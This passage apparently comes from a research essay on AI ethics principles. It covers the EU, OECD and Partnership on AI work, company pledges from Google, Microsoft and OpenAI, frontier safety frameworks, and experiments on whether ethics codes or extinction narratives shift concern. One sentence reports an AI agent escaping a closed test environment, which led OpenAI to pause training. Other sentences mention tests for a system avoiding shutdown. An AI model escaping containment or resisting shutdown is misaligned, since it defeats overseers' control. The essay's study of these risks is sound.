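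At least one of their proposals appears in the final text. The guidelines suggest having "red teams" try to break a system and rewarding outsiders who report its faults. Avin and Belfield had listed red teaming among the methods missing from the December draft, so the group must have added it during the months when their advice arrived. Their submission is a likely source but not a certain one, because many other people commented on the draft and red teaming was already common in computer security. The assessment list also has a question on whether a system could be dual-use and whether its developers took precautions, such as not publishing the research. The guidelines do not include the idea of monitoring hardware.

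CSER thus had more success with a practical security measure than the advocates of AGI had with their section, which shrank to a paragraph and a footnote. Red teaming is a specific practice, unlike "responsible AI". It is useful for a bank's software today and would be useful for a much more capable system, so people could accept it without settling the argument about AGI. Stix and Maas later recommended a similar approach.

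### The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the United Nations

The Future Society, a small nonprofit that began at Harvard's Kennedy School, had better access to governments than the four existential-risk organizations. It works on AI governance in general and does not fit the definition of an existential-risk organization, though it has taken an interest in AGI. Both co-founders of its AI Initiative were in the OECD's expert group. The OECD listed Nicolas Miailhe as a co-founder of the initiative, while Cyrus Hodes held a government seat as an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Hodes had also represented the initiative on the IEEE's committee on general principles.

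The Future Society also helped organize the Dubai conference that had offered a session on AGI. AGI was included when The Future Society could choose the topics, but not in the text that governments had to approve.

The Global Partnership on AI began its work in June 2020. That year, The Future Society prepared reports for the partnership's groups on responsible AI and on the pandemic. At the United Nations, FLI had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. In 2020 it joined France and Finland as a "champion" of the AI recommendation in the Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation. The recommendation was that AI systems should be explainable, people should remain accountable for them, and machines should not make decisions about life and death. FLI had again endorsed a text that fit its concerns but did not mention the largest of them, existential risk.

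### Why they joined, and why they wrote mildly

The organizations gave short, practical reasons for joining. Bostrom told the Future of Humanity Institute's readers that he was delighted to be "expanding our industry and nonprofit collaborations on AI safety". Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre, hoped for "new allies", according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence joins international coalition*. Much of the most advanced AI research also took place at DeepMind, Google and Facebook, so an organization that wanted to influence the people building such systems had good reason to work with them.

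Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the fullest explanation of the mild language. They were explaining why technical researchers so rarely wrote about existential risk, and spoke for themselves, though Critch worked at the Berkeley center that had joined the Partnership. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly at length, and suggested four reasons:

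- The problem involves so many people, now and in the future, that it is hard for a single researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, and these make better examples because they are concrete.
- The public first met the idea in science fiction, and sensational press reports put some academics off.

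The third and fourth reasons fit the record of these organizations well. The IEEE committee and CSER both preferred concrete measures to descriptions of disaster, and CSER openly objected to the apocalyptic story. Critch and Krueger considered the overlap with present problems an advantage because it would help people work together. They even thought fairness and accountability could become matters of survival if AI grew much more powerful.

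But they also saw a danger in the approach, because safety methods that work on present systems but fail on more capable ones "could yield a false sense of security". A company might pass every test its committee had designed and conclude that it was prepared. The SafeLife penalty is a small example. It worked on some still boards but did damage as soon as the board began to change.

### Objections from both sides

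Some critics thought nonprofits gave credibility to weak texts and got little in return, and the Partnership on AI was an obvious target. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* described it in 2017 as an "industry-led attempt to get ahead" of the issues raised by AI. Access Now, a digital rights organization, joined anyway, hoping to contribute to evidence-based policies. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethics was only a first step and also needed binding rules.

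Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on October 13, 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies that made them. Access Now did not complain about long-term risk in the letter. The displacement account predicts that existential-risk organizations would leave, but the organization in this well-known departure was a human rights group.

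If Access Now was right about the companies, its criticism also applies to FHI and FLI. Bostrom's friendly comment from 2016 was still on the Partnership's website years later, next to similar ones from well-known professors. Whatever he intended, it helped a group of large companies look responsible. In return, the existential-risk organizations got a working group on their subject and a research tool, which is more than Access Now thought it had received, but neither is a change in how a company builds AI.

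Other critics made the opposite objection, that these organizations brought a speculative agenda into policy. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who later co-founded AI Now, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted people from the discrimination existing systems already caused. Dan Weld made a similar complaint about Asilomar, and two academics reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its passage on AGI.

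This objection is reasonable against parts of the IEEE chapter. A review board for rapidly self-improving systems would have had nothing to review in 2016. The objection is much weaker against the organizations' other requests. Red teaming, whistleblower protection and understandable systems were useful right away, and human rights groups wanted some of the same things. Avoiding one of the two objections can also expose an organization to the other. If it talks openly about superintelligence, it invites the charge of speculation, and if it limits itself to red teaming, it can easily end up supporting a text that omits its main concern.

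### What membership lists can prove

A membership list is good evidence that an organization had the opportunity to raise its concerns. FHI could do so in the Partnership from May 2017, while MIRI could not, at least as a partner. A missing name is fairly good evidence that an organization did not participate directly, as with the four organizations absent from the OECD's list. Those four could still have advised a member or sent comments, as CSER did in Brussels.

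Listed affiliations are an imperfect guide to who was concerned about existential risk. Rossi worked for IBM and advised FLI. Mallah worked for both a software company and FLI, and the IEEE's list of committees names the company first. Searching the OECD's list for The Future Society turns up neither Miailhe nor Hodes. A count of organizations can therefore miss people who shared the concern. It can also include people who never raised it, because the lists do not record who attended meetings or what they said.

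To show that an organization influenced a document, we need evidence that the text changed. The strongest case is red teaming in the EU guidelines, which was absent from the draft, proposed in a dated submission and included in the final text. Even there, another commenter may have made the same suggestion. The IEEE's 2019 edition shows why names alone are not enough evidence. It lists Bourgon and Mallah as committee chairs but omits the chapter they were responsible for.

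## What companies did with their principles

Google and Microsoft set up working reviews based on their AI principles, and both companies turned down some business as a result. The reviews mostly concerned harm to individuals, and the companies later dropped some rules and cut some of the staff. OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its Charter, to stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI first, but it has never published a procedure for keeping that promise.

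### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, in which the company's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April and dozens resigned in May.

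Below its seven objectives, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy. These bans were more specific than the objectives but still left Google a lot of discretion. The ban on weapons covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury, and it is debatable whether software that picks out vehicles in drone footage does that. Google also planned to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. However, it let the Maven contract lapse, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

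On February 4, 2025, Google removed all four bans. The new wording in the table comes from SiliconANGLE (2025).

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm" | Ban removed |
| Weapons | None "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" | Ban removed |
| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | Ban removed |
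| Law and rights | No technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with the same principles, and with "user goals" |

Google kept the phrase about international law but changed it from a limit to one of several aims. EPIC complained that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language.

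Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape, and wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together (Fortune, 2025). When a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to the post, which did not mention the old promises, according to a separate Fortune article (2025). Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles eight years earlier, one of which opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons.

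The pledge lasted six years and eight months. Nobody outside Google could enforce it, and the company could drop it without anyone's permission. On the day Google removed it, Google DeepMind published a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe harm from its most advanced models. The pledge and the framework dealt with different dangers, so the removal is not evidence that Google cared less about catastrophic risk.

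### Google's reviews and its nine-day council

In the months after publishing the principles, Google set up a three-level review process. One team made the first assessment, senior experts gave advice, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. Kent Walker, who ran the company's legal and policy work, reported in December 2018 that Google had completed more than 100 reviews. It had also decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. In 2021 Reuters reported that Google's cloud division had refused to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat old biases about race and gender.

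Google gave up revenue in these cases, which is hard to explain if its principles were only for show. But we know about these cases mainly because Google or its staff chose to talk about them, so we can't judge from them how often reviews missed something they should have stopped.

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose members included Luciano Floridi, who had also sat on the EU's expert group. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One member resigned. On April 4, Google dissolved the council, which had never met, and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

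The council could only have given advice, so ending it did not remove a check on Google's products. But staff pressure had led Google to write its principles and then to end the council, which suggests that in 2018 and 2019 the company responded more readily to its employees than to any written principle.

### Microsoft's committee, standard and cuts

Microsoft had an AI committee and criteria for reviewing sensitive uses of AI before it published its principles. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website. In 2017 one of the committee's working groups wrote criteria for "sensitive uses" that needed a special review. Aether also helped write the six principles Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness,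 transparency, and accountability.

A proposed product needs the special review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing serious physical or psychological injury to an individual
- affecting an individual's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, housing or a job
- restricting an individual's human rights

According to Horvitz's page, these reviews led Microsoft to decline some deals and limit others. Smith gave an example in 2019, when he said Microsoft had refused to supply a California police agency with facial recognition for its officers' cars and body cameras.

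In 2019 Microsoft also created an Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews and wrote the Responsible AI Standard. The second version, from 2022, turns the principles into goals and requirements for product teams. The first goal under accountability is to assess a system's impact. When Microsoft published this version, it also withdrew a feature that was supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. By 2024 it was reviewing every flagship model before releasing it on its Azure OpenAI service, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

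This is the best argument that routinization succeeded. Microsoft wrote down a concern, gave an office responsibility for it, and changed products. But all three criteria are about an individual. The wording doesn't exclude a disaster that killed millions of people, since it would injure individuals, but the examples are about courts, credit and housing. A reviewer who followed them would have had little reason to ask whether people could keep control of a very capable system.

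Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. A manager told the remaining members that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023. WinBuzzer (2023) reported that former members felt betrayed. The company pointed to Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, which remained. At the time, Scott was also a chair of the Microsoft council that oversees responsible AI.

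A company could also skip its own review. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine advanced models before release. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board focused on "AI safety and alignment" and had reviewed GPT-4. The next year Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

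### DeepMind's ethics unit

DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society in October 2017. Verity Harding, who later joined the OECD's expert group, led it with Sean Legassick. Its themes included privacy and fairness, the economic effects of AI, and the risks of misuse and unintended consequences. Its outside advisers included Nick Bostrom and James Manyika. Manyika defended Google's new principles in 2025.

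There is little sign that DeepMind's new ethics unit drew people and attention away from long-term safety, as the displacement account would predict. DeepMind's technical safety researchers worked in a separate group, and a month after the unit opened, they published a set of tests for learning systems, including one for whether a system would avoid being switched off. The ethics unit also took on Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, as an adviser. But it was a research group, and DeepMind did not publicly give it any power over products.

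### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is a short text that groups its principles under four headings. It uses the term AGI 12 times and defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| Heading | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all; avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power"; put the duty to humanity first |
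| Long-term safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe; stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI first, and help it |
| Technical leadership | Stay at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would be too little |
| Cooperative orientation | Work with other institutions; publish less research in general over time but share more on safety |

OpenAI worried that a race to build AGI could leave no time for precautions, so it promised to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

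No other well-known company made a promise like this, and it would have been very expensive to keep. It was also easy to avoid, because the Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, how close it was and whether it was ahead. If two companies are nearly level, neither has clearly come close first, so the promise has least effect in a tight race, where it would be most useful. The technical leadership clause makes a tight race more likely because it commits OpenAI to staying near the front. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) reports that the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic had become race-like by September 2026. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise.

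Cooperation on a smaller scale also proved difficult. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that a plan for the two companies to test each other's models reached the contract stage and then collapsed. OpenAI did publish less, as its Charter had forecast. But when it withheld technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety, and the Charter does not mention competition as a reason for publishing less.

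On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentioned AGI only twice, and Euronews (2026) pointed out that the promise to step aside was gone. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI might slow down during those periods, but it would not have to give up its lead.

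In the new text, OpenAI described the danger more explicitly than in the Charter but promised less about it. Altman wrote of "preventing catastrophic harm" and of models that could help someone create a new pathogen, while the Charter had referred only to uses that "harm humanity". The continuity account instead predicts milder language with the same commitment.

The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the old promise intact after the new principles appeared, and OpenAI did not formally withdraw it. But in June 2026 the company named the five new principles as the guide for its work and public policy (OpenAI, 2026), so the Charter's status is unclear.

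OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, has gained some legal weight. California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a site run by critics of the restructuring, is that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But OpenAI changed its formal mission statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

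Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised the worry about a race again on November 30, 2026. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a laboratory prove its safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued that without shared rules cautious laboratories would fall behind, which OpenAI had said in writing in 2018 that it was willing to do.

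OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". If so, the pause is better evidence of concern than either set of principles. Agreements between companies may also create legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google that same month, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. A literal promise to stop competing with a rival might lead to a similar lawsuit.

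### What ethics staff told interviewers

Four interview studies cover the people whose job was to apply such principles. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published the first in 2019, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarizes it. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues published the second in 2021, and Ali and colleagues published the third in 2023. The fourth, *Minimum Viable Ethics*, appeared in 2024.

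| Study | Interviews | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, Moss and boyd | 17 ethics professionals at well-known companies | Faith in technical fixes, in the judgment of talented engineers and in the market |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners in 19 organizations | Decisions nobody answers for; work that starts only after a problem appears |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, mostly ethics staff | Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations |
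| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | 26 ethics staff at 8 US companies | No authority over products |

The most basic problem was that ethics teams lacked authority. One person in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had worked on a team that had managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to go around the company looking for one to work on. Product teams that let them in often did so because someone there was personally interested. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias.

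Metrics hindered ethics work. Product teams worked toward targets such as revenue or monthly users, and some feared that making their models fairer would also make them less accurate. Ethics staff also had to produce numbers of their own. One intern had to show that bad events linked to the platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down, and never saw anyone succeed. When staff recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and there was no answer.

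People who objected also took personal risks. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

The staff had some success, especially when they presented a problem as a matter of product quality or coming regulation. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". Some built tools that many teams could reuse, or added their questions to existing privacy reviews. *Minimum Viable Ethics* takes its title from the result, a narrow ethics that can address defects and legal duties but little else.

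Catastrophic risk fit poorly within those limits. During the principles boom, no law required companies to consider it and no customers had complained about it. Interviewees also found speculative harms hard to explain to product teams. None of the four studies was about staff working on superintelligence, but at least one such person later made a complaint like the ethics staff's. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Inside companies, product launches seem to have taken priority over both ethics and catastrophic risk, whereas the displacement account describes the two concerns as competing with each other.

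### What carried over into the frontier safety frameworks

In 2023, AI companies began adopting a new type of voluntary document, the frontier safety framework, which covers severe risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, after it and 15 other companies had promised at an international summit to write one.

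Their main innovation is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company must take a specified step. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff run standard tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering at several stages of a model's development, and repeat them at least every six months. If a model shows signs of a dangerous ability, experts test it more thoroughly, try to bring out everything it can do, and rate each ability as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating requires more security and safeguards before release. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

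| Ability | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps an expert create a new threat, or a moderately skilled person a known one | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for the unskilled |
| Cyberattacks | Helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Helps the unskilled exploit major weaknesses, or experts break into well-defended targets |
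| Autonomy | Does several days' worth of general work, or almost all coding at expert level | Automates all AI research at a fraction of the cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet set | Not yet set |

Little of the wording in these thresholds comes from the 2018 lists. Unlike the principle "Be built and tested for safety", the thresholds specify which test an engineer should run and what to do if a model fails, although terms such as "meaningful uplift" still require judgment.

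More of the administrative structure carried over. At Microsoft, models rated low or medium stay under the ordinary responsible AI program, and changes to the framework are reviewed by the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, who was once Aether's chief counsel. Aether's experts also studied GPT-4 months before its release, and the joint board with OpenAI used the Responsible AI Standard to prepare its reviews. An organization that already had reviewers, forms and a route to senior executives could take on a new kind of risk more easily than one starting from nothing. This is the strongest argument that the principles left something useful behind, even for catastrophic risk.

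The ideas in the frontier frameworks came from elsewhere. The IEEE's 2016 chapter on superintelligence had already proposed triggers for special reviews, such as a sudden jump in performance. Paul Christiano, a member of the chapter's committee, later founded the research group that helped to develop the first frontier frameworks. In 2023 he also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argued for testing models for dangerous abilities. His co-authors included Shahar Avin of CSER, Jack Clark, who had sat on the OECD's expert group, and the DeepMind ethicist Iason Gabriel. Some of the same people were therefore involved in both the boom and the frameworks, but most of them already worried about advanced AI, and hardly any came through work on the companies' own lists of principles.

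Like the principles, the frameworks have the weakness of leaving decisions to the company. Microsoft's executives make the final decision on release after internal experts recommend it, and the company can revise its framework, as Google revised its pledge. California law requires large developers to publish major changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but doesn't require them to get approval first.

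Microsoft was also late to address loss of control, the danger at the center of the 2014 alarm about AI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set thresholds only for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Microsoft added loss of control a year later, after new rules in the EU, California and New York. At that point it was still researching how to test for loss of control and how much of the risk to accept.

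## Experiments on codes of ethics and on competing worries about AI

Ethics staff could tell interviewers that product launches took priority over principles, but not what engineers would have done without them. Randomized experiments are better suited to that question because only chance decides who sees a code. The few that exist address whether a code changes what engineers do and whether attention to one worry about AI reduces attention to another. No published experiment appears to have tested whether messages about ethics or fairness lower concern about catastrophic risk, which is the effect the displacement account depends on.

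### The ACM code and 11 dilemmas

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

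All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum about matters such as collecting users' data, and four came from an earlier experiment with business students. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid a car's emissions during inspections. In each situation, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers had run a pilot to look for situations that divided people, because a code isn't needed when the answer is obvious.

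The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result. McNamara and colleagues reported "no evidence that the ACM code of ethics influences ethical decision making".

The experiment was too small to show that the code has no influence. If half the control group would choose a certain action, a comparison of 49 professionals who saw the code with 56 who did not had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code raised that share to about 76%. For the students, 29 of whom saw the code and 34 of whom did not, the share would have had to rise to about 83%. If the code had moved professionals from 50% to 60%, a meaningful effect for a page of text, the experiment would have missed it more than four times in five. Detecting such a change reliably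 takes about 390 people in each group, and more after correcting for testing 11 situations at once.

The published counts contain one large gap. In a situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who did not. On its own, this difference would be significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.02). But even if a code has no effect, 11 independent tests have a 43% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

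The comparison was also narrow, because the control group had read that their employer had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured what a detailed code adds to a general statement, rather than to no statement at all. Participants reported what they would do, without the pressure of a deadline or a manager.

One unplanned finding may be more useful. None of the nineteen students who recognized the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, while some of the others would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways that explain the result. If remembering a scandal does influence engineers more than a code does, concern about catastrophic risk is at a disadvantage, because engineers have no such scandal to remember.

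Critics including Hagendorff have used the result against AI guidelines, as has *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, although the ACM code is about computing in general. There seems to be no published replication with either the ACM code or an AI principles document. Results from experiments in other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

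### Experiments with people who build or buy AI

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured what engineers produced rather than what they intended. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them at a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's math scores from the kind of information found on a job application. Some got representative training data, and the rest got unrepresentative data. One group with unrepresentative data also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another got the reminder plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for the problem.

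Most of the bias came from the data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not understand it, and they wrote worse programs than people who had received only the reminder.

For an engineer, Google's fairness principle would be close to a reminder about bias. So a short ethical text can change technical work, though not necessarily in the way its writers hoped. But the effect is small and gives the displacement account little support. If engineers mostly ignore even practical advice on fairness, a fairness principle is unlikely to have drawn much of their effort away from catastrophic risk. For the account to hold, the documents would have had to influence other readers, such as officials, executives and journalists.

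Managers do respond to some messages about AI ethics. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues studied more than a thousand US managers and showed some of them proposed regulations. Those managers then considered safety, privacy, bias and transparency more important, and were less inclined to adopt AI. The texts described possible laws, so we can't infer whether a voluntary code would have the same effect.

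Fear of legal trouble may explain part of such effects. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) had people with management experience read newspaper-style opinion pieces between two business cases. A piece arguing that AI bias is unavoidable lowered their recommendation to adopt a system by 0.28 standard deviations and raised their estimate of the likelihood of lawsuits and bad publicity by 0.19. The study did not ask about catastrophic risk.

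### Whether stories about extinction distract from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

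Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

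The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The last column is the p-value, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
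| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's uncorrected p-values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its 10-point ratings of immediate risks is unlikely. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines.

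The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and concludes from the results that existential-risk stories clearly raise concern about immediate harms. After correction, only the first study supports that. The control group read nothing, so some of the increase could come from reading any bad news about AI.

### The direction nobody has tested

Hoes and Gilardi tested Crawford and Weld's complaint about superintelligence, which is the reverse of the displacement account's claim, and we can't infer one from the other. Participants considered immediate risks much more likely than existential ones. Worry about familiar harms may persist, while worry about a speculative harm may fade when a more concrete one comes up. Or the speculative worry may start so low that it can't fall much. A reader commenting on the blog post made the same objection and wanted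 research in the other direction before anyone claimed that the two concerns never compete.

The third study may already contain part of an answer, because the people who read about immediate risks also rated existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi plot those ratings but do not report an estimate of the difference from the control group in the article. Their data are public, so someone could calculate it, though this would test the effect of news about harms rather than of a principles document.

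Message tests do not show whether one warning about AI weakens another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public more than warnings of extinction, but a message can be more persuasive than another without reducing the other's effect.

### Whether voluntary promises reassure people

A principles document could also reduce concern by making people think somebody is already dealing with the problem. Researchers have tested this idea on environmental promises by measuring support for regulation.

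For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Hearing about fairly modest programs made all three groups less eager for strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

Later results were much weaker. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who learned of these efforts were more likely to think that the problem was being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law, but also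 that Walmart would not fight a law, which was associated with more support. When the team repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide program, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop in support of less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the message.

The one related result on AI comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. The messages praised the technology rather than its makers' ethics, but the result suggests that reassurance about AI can reduce support for regulation.

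Because these results are about support for regulation, they bear on the charge of ethics washing more than on the displacement account.

### An experiment on the displacement account

A direct test would be affordable. All participants would first read the same short article on Bostrom's scenario, because the alarm about AI came before the ethics principles and because concern has to start high enough for a drop to be measurable. Each participant would then be randomly assigned a second text.

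| Group | Second text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An article on computer chess | Comparison |
| 2 | News about biased software and lost privacy | Distraction by another worry |
| 3 | A company's principles on fairness, privacy and safety | Reassurance |
| 4 | The same principles plus a sentence on catastrophic risk | Whether a mild clause keeps concern alive |

Participants would rate from 1 to 10 how worried they are that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction, before seeing questions about any other risk. This rating would be the main outcome. Participants could also divide a fixed research budget among several AI problems, but that should be a secondary measure because giving more to fairness automatically leaves less for something else. Asking everyone again two weeks later would show whether an effect lasts.

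The effect to look for should be small. The opinion pieces on AI bias moved managers' views on that very subject by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and a side effect on a different worry is probably at the low end or below. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With *d* = 0.1, this gives 2 × 2.80² / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, such an effect is a quarter of a point on the scale.

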